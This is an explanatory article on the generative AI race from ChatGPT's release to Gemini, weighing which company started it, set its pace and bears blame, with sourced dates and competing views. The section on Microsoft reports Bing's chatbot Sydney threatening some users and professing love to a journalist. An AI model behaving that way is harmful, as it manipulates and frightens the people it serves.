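# Who started the generative AI race after ChatGPT, who set its pace, and who is responsible

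## What happened between November 2022 and December 2023

In the generative AI race, companies have since late 2022 sped up the release and scaling of AI models that produce text, images and other content because of what their rivals were doing or might do. Many accounts date the race from 30 November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Over the next year or so, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic released competing products, and Elon Musk founded xAI to build another. People used the word "race" as a complaint almost from the beginning. In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked them to pause their largest training projects for at least six months.

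### Language models and chatbots

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. Its core training task is to predict the next word in a document from the words before it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it attributed most of the model's abilities to this stage of training. A model with only this training is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with an answer or with anything else that could plausibly follow a question in a document.

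To make a chatbot, a company trains the model further so that it can hold a conversation. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second program, called a reward model, that scores replies. Over several rounds, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot towards replies that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

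When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the new part was mostly the product, a free chat window open to the public. OpenAI had already used the same methods on an earlier model, InstructGPT, and the model underneath ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year.

GPT-4, by contrast, was a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also reported that it had correctly forecast one measure of GPT-4's prediction error from models trained with 10,000 times less computing power, though some abilities remained hard to predict. If larger training runs improve models this reliably, a company can get a more capable model by spending more, and it has reason to worry about what its rivals are spending.

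### The companies in late 2022

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders included Musk and Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and had about 375 employees by early 2023. These details come from a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, which Picciano (2023) reproduced in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

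Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and more in 2021, and in January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a further "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment". DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted that Microsoft did not disclose the sum; Roose put the deal at $10 billion. Microsoft also owned Bing, a search engine that competed with Google's, so it had its own use for a good chatbot.

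Google had done much of the underlying research. In 2017 its researchers published the Transformer, the model design that "allowed ChatGPT to exist in the first place", according to *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* (Albergotti, 2023). Google had also unveiled a conversational model, LaMDA, about two years before it announced a public chatbot, according to *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Its two main AI labs, Google Brain and the DeepMind lab it had bought in 2014, worked separately, according to *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

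Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees and led by one of them, Dario Amodei. In late 2022 it was working on a chatbot but had not released it to the public. By early February 2023 it already had a cloud computing partnership with Google. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released a chatbot called BlenderBot some months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Meta took down another project, Galactica, after three days.

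xAI did not exist yet. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and had criticised the company often since then.

### The dates

Some of the dates are less certain than they look. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT now shows only the year, but Willison (2025) quoted Altman's announcement thread of 30 November 2022, in which Altman called the chatbot "an early demo of what's possible". The date for GPT-4, 14 March 2023, is the day Willison (2023) quoted from OpenAI's announcement.

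Google's "code red", an internal declaration that a rival's product is an emergency, is harder to date. Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, summarised the New York Times report of it on 21 December, so Google's managers declared it within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. The pause letter is dated 22 March, but GBH (2023) covered it on 29 March, so going by the news coverage puts it a week later. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, cited a Nevada filing showing that Musk had incorporated xAI, under the name X.AI, in March, four months before announcing it.

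Some companies announced products before making them widely available. Anyone could try ChatGPT free from the first day. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 but opened it only to "trusted testers", and launched it more widely in March. Microsoft (2023) opened the new Bing as a limited preview with a waiting list. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) invited businesses to request access. Musk posted about xAI's chatbot, Grok, on 4 November. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot* (2023) described it as in early testing, and Fox 13 Seattle's *Elon Musk debuts 'Grok' AI bot to rival ChatGPT* reported that only a select group of US users had it. The table gives announcement dates. Its last two sources are *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), a note to staff from DeepMind's chief executive, and *Introducing Gemini*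 (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023).

| Date | Who | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT as a free research preview | Willison |
| By 21 December 2022 | Google | Declares a code red over ChatGPT | Hemmadi |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft | Extends its investment in OpenAI by several billion dollars | OpenAI |
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announces Bard, running on a small version of LaMDA | Pichai |
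| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft | Previews the new Bing, running on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT | Microsoft |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users, with a waiting list for developers | Willison |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Offers its chatbot Claude beyond a closed test group | Anthropic |
| 22 March 2023 (date on the letter) | Future of Life Institute | Calls for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute |
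| 20 April 2023 | Google | Merges Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind | Hassabis |
| 12 July 2023 | Musk | Announces xAI | Metz and McBride |
| 4 November 2023 | xAI | Unveils Grok | SiliconANGLE |
| 6 December 2023 | Google | Announces Gemini, its largest model to date | Pichai and Hassabis |

### What "who started it" can mean

The phrase runs together three questions: who moved first, who made others move faster, and who is to blame.

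Google had a conversational model before OpenAI had ChatGPT, and Meta released a chatbot to the public before OpenAI did, so either has a better claim than OpenAI to being first. But most of the argument about the race is about the effect these products had. Meta's BlenderBot seems not to have started a race. ChatGPT came later, but it prompted a code red at Google within three weeks and had more than 30 million users within about two months, by Roose's figures.

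Blame depends not only on who caused the race but also on what the people in charge could foresee, what else they could have done and how good their reasons were. Roose reported that some OpenAI employees doubted the chatbot would succeed and that its popularity shocked people inside the company. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, an article for the product's third anniversary, described OpenAI as having "accidentally started an arms race". If that is right, OpenAI could have caused the race without deserving much blame, unless it was careless. A company that joined later, when the risks were being publicly debated, could deserve more blame even if it had a smaller effect.

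The following terms describe companies' causal roles without assigning blame. The starter is the company whose action caused the others to speed up. A pace-setter is a company whose releases or spending make rivals move faster at a given time, whether or not it was the starter. A follower is a company that speeds up or enters the field in response to another company's move.

A company can change roles or hold two at once. Google was a follower in December 2022. Three years later, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI as Google's Gemini surged, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). At that moment, Google was the pace-setter and OpenAI the follower. OpenAI may also have been a follower when it started the race, if it hurried ChatGPT out because of a rival's chatbot.

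### How to recognise a reaction

A company is a follower if it would have moved more slowly without its rival. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best available evidence comes from inside the company, such as an order from senior executives that mentions the rival, a changed launch date, or staff moved off other work.

Through 2022, by Roose's account, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. Then in mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot built on an older model in two weeks, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. Roose's sources said some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, cited four people who said Altman gave the order after OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

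The evidence for the change of plan looks solid, but the motive is less certain because it rests on recollections from anonymous sources, in the Reuters case more than three years after the event. Willison also cited a Forbes account that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot and returned to it in November after the alternatives failed to catch on internally. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on how much the rival mattered.

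The evidence about Google is better. Grant and Metz, the New York Times reporters who broke the code red story, drew on a memo and an audio recording for their account of Pichai upending the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Both records were made at the time and concerned a named rival, which makes them about as good as this kind of evidence gets.

Public announcements are much weaker evidence of motive. Pichai's Bard post mentions neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT and presents the chatbot as another step in Google's years of work. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, covered the announcement the same day as a move against ChatGPT. The motive for merging Google's labs is similarly ambiguous. Hassabis told staff that they needed to "work with greater speed" and named no competitor, while Alba and Love (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to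 keep from falling behind. Hassabis's note is good evidence that Google meant to speed up. The reporters inferred that competition was the reason, which is likely given the code red four months earlier.

It is easy to overrate closeness in time as evidence that one company was reacting to another. GPT-4 and Claude came out on the same day, but Anthropic had been testing Claude with partners for months and OpenAI had spent six months refining GPT-4's behaviour, so neither company can have built its model in answer to the other's launch. The same applies to Bard and the new Bing, which were announced a day apart, because a company can move an announcement at short notice but a model takes many months to build. Fortune (2023) pointed out that OpenAI was already deep into developing GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT. GPT-4's release in March is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT's success made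 OpenAI itself go faster. Better evidence about the followers would be a plan made before 30 November 2022 that changed afterwards. An article on the AI Now Institute's site was suitably cautious in judging that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

### Four views

People who disagree about the race mostly fall into four camps. The first holds that OpenAI started it, because ChatGPT's success led to what *ChatGPT turns 1 today* (Capelouto, 2023) called an "arms race" among the technology giants to release competing bots. The second holds Microsoft and Google mainly responsible, because they turned a popular product into a contest over search in February 2023. *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (Goldman, 2023) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, declared that month that the "race starts today". The third says the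 race began years before ChatGPT, among founders whose quarrels, according to the Barrington Hills Observer (2023), split them into rival labs and added competition with each split. The fourth criticizes Anthropic and xAI, arguing that people who had warned about the dangers of AI made the race worse by joining it.

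## The view that OpenAI started the race

The case against OpenAI depends on a decision its executives made in mid-November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out. If they hurried the chatbot out because of a rival, OpenAI was already racing before Google or Microsoft had anything to respond to. Most of the public argument concerns what happened after the release.

Two press accounts describe the decision in detail. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) appeared in the New York Times two months after the launch. Reuters published its account on 11 June 2026, in a long article about the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic.

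### The decision to release

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing GPT-4. Altman demonstrated the model at Bill Gates's house on 24 August, according to a draft book by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Heath found the draft among the court exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and described it in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

According to Reuters, some OpenAI employees were working on what they called a "super-assistant", which ran on the company's most advanced models, while John Schulman, one of the founders, was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Reuters's account fits the plan that Roose's sources had described three years earlier.

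In mid-November, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Reuters reported that he told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and one person recalled the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Roose reported that the order to release "Chat with GPT-3.5" free to the public confused some of the staff, who had been working all year towards a much better model.

OpenAI didn't have time to build a chatbot from scratch, so it updated one it had never released. The chatbot ran on an improved version of GPT-3, which dated from 2020. The company shortened the chatbot's name and released it as ChatGPT thirteen days after the announcement.

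OpenAI's board seems to have had no part in the decision to launch ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Another former director, Tasha McCauley, confirmed in a deposition that Altman's failure to tell the board beforehand was one of the incidents that led it to fire him a year later. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch either, according to an Atlantic passage quoted in Willison (2023).

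### How far to trust the two accounts

Roose cited three anonymous people with knowledge of OpenAI's workings for the original plan, and Reuters cited four anonymous people for its account. OpenAI declined to comment to Roose. Some people may have talked to both, so there may be fewer than seven sources in total. The accounts agree on the abandoned plan, the two-week order and the worry about competition.

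The accounts differ on who the competitor was. Roose wrote that some executives feared "rival companies" would upstage them, but he didn't name any. Only Reuters named Anthropic, in an article about its rivalry with OpenAI. By June 2026 the two companies were bitter rivals, and both were preparing to list on the stock market. People looking back then might well remember Anthropic as the whole reason for ChatGPT's release.

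Documents from 2022 suggest that OpenAI's leaders were also thinking about Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had become popular that summer. On 1 October, Altman emailed the board about releasing a language model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Willison published the email after it came out in the Musk case. In text messages from that year, which Heath reproduced, Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, objected to getting a model out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" because of a rumour that Stability was about to release a similar one.

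Neither document is about ChatGPT, so neither can establish why OpenAI released it. But both were written at the time by named people, and they show OpenAI's leaders discussing almost the same move, a hurried release because of something they had heard about a competitor. That makes the anonymous accounts much easier to believe. It also makes Roose's vaguer reference to competitors in general look safer than the later report's naming of one.

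OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more mundane explanation on the record. According to Tech Newsday's summary of one interview, *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity*, test users did not know what to ask the chatbot, and an attempt to build chatbots that were experts in particular fields failed, so OpenAI released the general one as a last-ditch effort. In another interview, reported in Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*, he said, "None of us were that enamored by it." His account explains why OpenAI ended up with a general chatbot, but not why staff got two weeks.

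A wish for feedback explains the timing a little better. Roose's sources said executives also reasoned that an early release would help them improve the new model, and feedback for GPT-4 was only useful if it arrived before GPT-4 was finished. That gave OpenAI a reason, unrelated to its rivals, to release something in the autumn. But it doesn't explain the short notice to staff, since a company that only wanted feedback could have given them a month.

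Money may have played a part. Musk's lawyers say that OpenAI was negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft during those months, and that Microsoft wanted to see $100 million in revenue first. This claim comes from one side's filing in a lawsuit, and ChatGPT was an odd way to raise revenue quickly because it was free to use and expensive to run. Competition remains the best explanation of the timing, but it was probably not the only reason for the release.

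### How many people used it

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, by Altman's count. Later in December, Brockman tweeted that it had reached two million. Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such fast growth, two people who saw the exchange told Roose.

After that the figures differ widely. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) estimated "5 million-plus" early in the new year. Roose's figure of more than 30 million after two months came from two people who knew the numbers and put visits at about five million a day. The best-remembered figure is 100 million, which *Big Tech Muscles In* (Weise, Metz and colleagues, 2023) said ChatGPT passed "within a few weeks". Willison traced that number to SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from data collected by browser extensions, and considered the 30 million much more reliable.

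He is probably right, since people inside OpenAI could see its user counts and SimilarWeb could not. But none of these reports defined "users", which can mean people who signed up, came back or visited once, so some of the gap may come from counting different things.

This matters little to the question of who started the race. Google's managers had declared their code red by 21 December, when the publicly known number of users was in the low millions, so they cannot have been reacting to 100 million users, or even 30 million. A couple of million within weeks was already alarming enough, given that Instagram took nearly a year to reach its first ten million.

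### The case at its strongest

Companies are not usually to blame when competitors follow their products, so the simple version of the charge, that OpenAI released a hit and others copied it, is weak.

The better argument for this view concerns OpenAI's motive. OpenAI had planned to release a chatbot a few months later with a better model, but it dropped that plan because executives feared someone else might release one first. No rival had yet done so, which means OpenAI made the first public move in the race. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude early in 2022 but was holding it back for what it later described as safety research.

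OpenAI was a follower in a narrow sense, since it sped up in response to Anthropic, but it was responding to a rumour about a project. If developing a chatbot in private were enough to start a race, then Google, with its unreleased LaMDA, started one well before Anthropic did, and nearly every company in the field would count as a starter. It seems more sensible to reserve the word for the company whose public action changed what the others did.

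There is good evidence that ChatGPT changed what the big technology companies did. Weise and colleagues interviewed more than 80people, including executives and researchers, and drew on internal documents and recordings. They found that the companies already had systems that could chat, but had been slow to release them for fear of misbehaving chatbots and of economic and legal trouble. After ChatGPT, those fears counted for less. The companies still considered safety, but the reporters wrote that worries about it were "shunted aside", at least for a while.

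According to this account, Google and the others already had the technology and were choosing to wait, and ChatGPT made waiting look like a mistake. This is a stronger finding than the appearance of rival products soon afterwards, which could have been ordinary imitation if the companies had lacked the technology. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the outcome "a race to the bottom" and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them.

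A weakness of this argument is that the companies may have been about to abandon their caution anyway, and one successful chatbot from anyone could have been enough to make them do it. In that case, OpenAI would still have started the race, but that would matter less.

### The CSET paper and Altman's objection

One of the best-known versions of the charge came from Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board. In October 2023 she published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

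The paper is about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. Its main idea is the costly signal, a statement or action that will harm the sender if the sender doesn't follow through. Outsiders have more reason to believe a company that gives up revenue for the sake of safety than one that merely says it cares about safety, because the statement alone requires no sacrifice.

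The authors cited Anthropic's decision to delay Claude until another company had released something similar as an example. They wrote that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". They contrasted this with OpenAI, which published alongside GPT-4 a "system card", a document about a model's risks and safeguards.

The sentence is a milder criticism of OpenAI than people often assume. It describes corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur", so the criticism falls mainly on the companies that hurried to respond. It is also a passing remark in a paper about signalling, which was not designed to measure ChatGPT's effects. It adds little to the newspaper reporting as evidence about the race, and matters more because of who wrote it. Toner was one of the few people with formal authority over OpenAI, and she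 was willing to put her name to the view that its most famous product had made others careless.

Altman reprimanded Toner over the paper and told colleagues in an email that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach. Futurism reported this, citing New York Times reporters who had seen the email. His reported concern about the damage a director's paper could do at that moment was reasonable for a chief executive, but it does not address the claim about corner-cutting.

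The quarrel was also connected to a fight for control of the board. The essayist Gwern, whom Willison quoted during the crisis that November, thought the paper was a pretext and that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority. If so, the quarrel had much to do with OpenAI's internal politics and is little evidence of whether Toner and her co-authors were right.

### OpenAI's defence

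Inside OpenAI, people called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", and the company's public language in November 2022 was similarly modest. In the launch post, OpenAI said it was releasing the model to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Altman soon called the chatbot "incredibly limited" and told people not to rely on it for anything important.

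The people who built ChatGPT have since said much the same. "It couldn’t even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus told The Verge in *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). In MIT Technology Review's March 2023 oral history, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, he said the team did not want to oversell the chatbot as a big advance.

Their forecasts were low as well. The night before the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, about a tenth of the number who used it in the first five days. Schulman had expected the chatbot to gain a following, but not mainstream popularity.

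Most of these accounts come from people at OpenAI who are defending themselves, so they deserve some skepticism, but the company's actions are consistent with them. Sign-ups overwhelmed the servers almost at once, and engineers had to pull computing power from other projects. Forbes reported that OpenAI moved part of the load onto its training supercomputer and gave lower priority to work on later models, including GPT-4. The company would have been better prepared if it had expected a hit, so its surprise looks genuine.

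The label "research preview" deserves more suspicion. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, published by Briefly with an extract from The Atlantic, reports that managers told staff not to frame the release as a product launch, and that some employees were nervous that OpenAI was rushing out something unfinished. According to the same extract, Altman wanted to see how ordinary people would use the technology and to beat a competitor to market. OpenAI could have limited a research preview to a few thousand testers, but it opened this one to anybody with a web browser, and a wider release better served the aim of beating a competitor.

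OpenAI's other defence, made in the launch post, is that ChatGPT was the latest step in its "iterative deployment", in which it releases a series of systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. It said that lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, a model for writing computer code, had already shaped the safeguards in ChatGPT. It hoped the public would find "issues that we are not already aware of".

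The larger argument associated with this approach is that society also needs practice, because people, schools and lawmakers can adjust more easily to a series of modest systems than to one very powerful system that arrives without warning. The learning OpenAI described in its launch post was mostly its own, not society's. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, came closer to the larger argument in February 2023, after the new Bing told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Fortune (2023) reported that Scott called this "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having" and said that nobody could discover such things in a lab.

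This argument has some merit. Under the original plan, OpenAI would have released its chatbot and GPT-4 to the public at the same time. Instead, people had more than three months with a weaker model first. New York City's schools, for instance, had to decide how to handle machine-written homework while the chatbot was still fairly bad at writing it, and they banned the chatbot. By the standard of gradual release, releasing the older model first was better.

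The argument for gradual release works only if the later steps are also gradual. A release that makes every other company hurry may warn society earlier but leave it less time to respond. Whether ChatGPT gave people more or less time to adapt depends on how much it sped up later development, which OpenAI could not have known in November 2022. The argument also gives no reason for a two-week deadline.

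### Whether surprise is an excuse

OpenAI's two accounts of the release are hard to reconcile. If executives thought hardly anyone would notice the chatbot, it is odd that they abandoned their earlier plan so that they could release it before a rival's. One explanation is that people at OpenAI disagreed. The doubters in the betting pool did not set the schedule, and Altman wrote on launch day that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal". Another explanation, probably close to the truth, is that OpenAI's leaders expected the chatbot to matter a great deal to researchers, investors and competing labs but expected the general public to ignore it.

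If ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI, that excuses the company for some things but not for others. It could not reasonably have foreseen a code red at Google within three weeks, or that several of the world's largest companies would reorganise around chatbots. Anyone judging by the failure of Meta's BlenderBot would have expected ChatGPT to have little effect. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the full scale of what followed as if the company had chosen it.

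But OpenAI's executives could easily have foreseen a smaller version of the same reaction, because a rumour about a competitor's chatbot had just been enough to make them abandon their own schedule. Even without expecting a million users, they had every reason to think that a real chatbot, free and open to everyone, would put at least as much pressure on the other labs.

OpenAI's leaders may, however, have sincerely believed that releasing first would leave them with fewer rivals. In his October email, Altman told the board that releasing a model openly tends to discourage others from releasing equally powerful ones, and that newcomers then find it harder to raise money. Murati also wrote of keeping OpenAI's lead and reducing competition. They were discussing a downloadable model, and it isn't clear that they applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT. If they did, they misjudged the effect badly.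 The belief was also convenient for the company in the lead, and acting on it was still a way of competing.

The excuse also no longer applied by the first week of February 2023, because OpenAI knew by then what it had released. Altman tried to dampen the excitement, though Roose's sources said this was partly because he worried about a backlash from regulators and inflated hopes for later models. In the same weeks, the company began selling a $20 monthly subscription and reached its deal with Microsoft, which planned to put the technology into Bing. OpenAI made those decisions after the surprise, when it could already see Google hurrying to catch up.

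## The view that Microsoft and Google turned a popular product into a race

People who hold the second view accept that a company as small as OpenAI can make a popular product, but say that this alone doesn't start a race. They say the race began in the first full week of February 2023, when Microsoft and Google, two of the largest companies in the world, started responding to each other publicly. In a broadcast that WUSF (2023) carried that June, the host stressed how consequential both companies were and how close together they had moved.

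Only Google had its core product at stake in the contest. Fortune (2023) put the Google business under threat at $162 billion. Bing was a sideline for Microsoft, so the company could attack Google's most important product without risking its own. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, cited StatCounter figures that gave Google about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%.

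### Microsoft's plans before ChatGPT

Microsoft had the idea of using a language model in search before ChatGPT was released. In *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, Nadella told The Verge that he first saw a raw version of the model behind the new Bing in the summer of 2022. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English, and decided it would be a "game-changer" for search.

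Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints a New York Times investigation that drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. According to the investigation, around May 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that the technology behind a chatbot Microsoft was planning could spread disinformation through Facebook groups, weaken people's critical thinking and undermine society's shared basis of facts. That summer, Nadella concluded that the technology was ready and pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt it.

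Microsoft was planning a chatbot about half a year before ChatGPT came out, and it would probably have put chat into Bing in 2023 even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot of its own. It therefore cannot say that OpenAI's success pushed it into the race. The second view also gets Microsoft's part slightly wrong, because Microsoft already had a plan to attack Google, and ChatGPT's popularity gave that plan a much bigger audience.

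The $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested in January 2023 was part of the same plan, and came on top of about $3 billion since 2019, according to Bove. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft expected to earn money both as an investor in OpenAI and from products that used its models. He also said Microsoft had spent about four years building the specialised computing infrastructure on which OpenAI trained those models. ChatGPT therefore had more resources behind it than OpenAI's staff of 375 suggests, and the contrast in size between OpenAI and the two giants, Microsoft and Google, is less sharp than it first seems.

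### Nadella's challenge to Google

Nadella presented the new Bing on 7 February at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, with Altman on stage beside him. Bass (2023) reported that day that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers in search. In the interviews that followed, Nadella repeatedly spoke of a race. "A new race is starting," he told Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Gruber (2023). He told CBS that it was "a new race" in the largest category of software. He told Patel that Google was the "800-pound gorilla" of search, that he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance, and that "I want people to know that we made them dance."

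In the same interview, Patel put Bing's revenue at about $11 billion a year. Nadella replied that companies very rarely get the chance to "start a new race" in which each gain adds to their own profit while "someone else has to play to protect it all". He understood that Google would have to respond because it had so much to lose, and that was part of the appeal.

In the months after ChatGPT's release, Nadella said more clearly than any other chief executive that he intended to race. He named Google as his opponent and said he wanted it to respond, while OpenAI's managers told staff not to treat ChatGPT as a product launch and Pichai announced Bard without mentioning a competitor. Nadella also used the word "race" in so many interviews that it was almost certainly a prepared message.

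Nadella's claim to have made Google dance exaggerated what Microsoft had achieved, though, because ChatGPT had already pushed Google to act. Google's managers had declared their code red by 21 December, seven weeks before the Bing event. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in late January that the attention around ChatGPT was creating pressure inside both Google and Meta to move faster, and that Meta employees were sharing memos urging the company to approve AI projects more quickly.

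The race Nadella described was also narrower than the one that worried the signatories of the pause letter six weeks later. He wanted search users, whom companies can compete for with the models they already have, while the signatories were concerned about ever more powerful models. In practice the two races were hard to separate, because the new Bing ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet released under its own name, and Google had to build something to match it.

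Eight months after the launch, Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported that he attributed his earlier optimism to "exuberance" and said the prize was perhaps an increase in market share from 3% to 3.5%. According to TechCentral, he had said in February that Google's advantage as the incumbent would matter less this time. But in court he said AI might make Google's position even stronger.

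The Decoder pointed out that Nadella had a reason to play Bing down in his testimony, because a strong Bing would have helped Google's defence. He had just as good a reason to talk it up at its launch, so neither statement reliably shows what he expected. But the testimony concerned Microsoft's chances of winning, and he never took back his statement that he wanted to make Google respond.

### Sydney and the warnings inside Microsoft

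On the day of the launch, Nadella said it was important for AI to have "human preferences and societal norms" (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). Within days Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, was threatening some users and professing love to others, including Roose. GBH (2023) reported that critics thought Microsoft had hurried to be the first big technology company with such a chatbot. They thought the company might not have studied how strange the replies could become in a long conversation, and that more laboratory testing might have caught the problem.

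Microsoft's ethicists had warned the company about its chatbot in 2022 documents that dealt mostly with disinformation and its effects on society. Some argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a program that sometimes made up details. In the reported warnings, no one predicted that the chatbot would declare its love for a journalist. Microsoft had already seen a chatbot go wrong in public, when it withdrew Tay after users prodded it into racist replies. It is fair to say that Microsoft ignored advice about putting a chatbot into a search engine, but showing that it knew about Sydney's behavior and launched anyway would require evidence from tests of the chatbot itself.

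The process around the launch looks worse than the forecasting. Three people involved told the New York Times that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train the model, even though transparency was one of Microsoft's principles. Five current and former employees said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its own responsible AI guidelines. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office that wrote those guidelines, replied that key people had access to the training data and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

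Microsoft was also shrinking Ethics and Society, one of its main ethics teams. The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost in Chatbots, Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft moved most of the remaining members to other groups. Seven stayed and joined daily meetings with the Bing team. After the launch, the ethics team recorded its worries that people would rely on the chatbot too much or take it for a human, and in mid-March Microsoft laid the team off. Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. That may well be true, but a company worried by what had just happened with Sydney would have had good reason to keep these seven.

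That same month, Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email, which the New York Times later saw, that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run simply because it started first, and that the difference could come down to weeks. The email was one executive's view, not company policy, but he wrote it only weeks after Sydney had embarrassed Microsoft, and it is the frankest argument for speed over caution from either company. His argument turned out to be wrong about search. Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, noted that Bing was still a "bit player" that October, after Microsoft had spent $13 billion on its partnership with OpenAI.

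### Who declared Google's code red

In their original report, Grant and Metz attributed the code red to "Google's management". *ChatGPT, an OpenAI product could be the first real threat in decades*, an extract from a New York Times article published a month later, states that Pichai declared the code red and upended existing plans. Other reporters repeated this, and it became the standard version.

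Pichai told Newton and Roose (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, "I did not issue a code red." He said that he was asking teams to move with urgency, and that other people had probably sent emails saying there was a code red to get things done. He does not seem to have changed his account since. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported that in autumn 2025 he confirmed the intense pressure inside Google after ChatGPT, but it did not quote him admitting that he had issued a code red. Nobody asked him about it when he returned to the same podcast for Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026).

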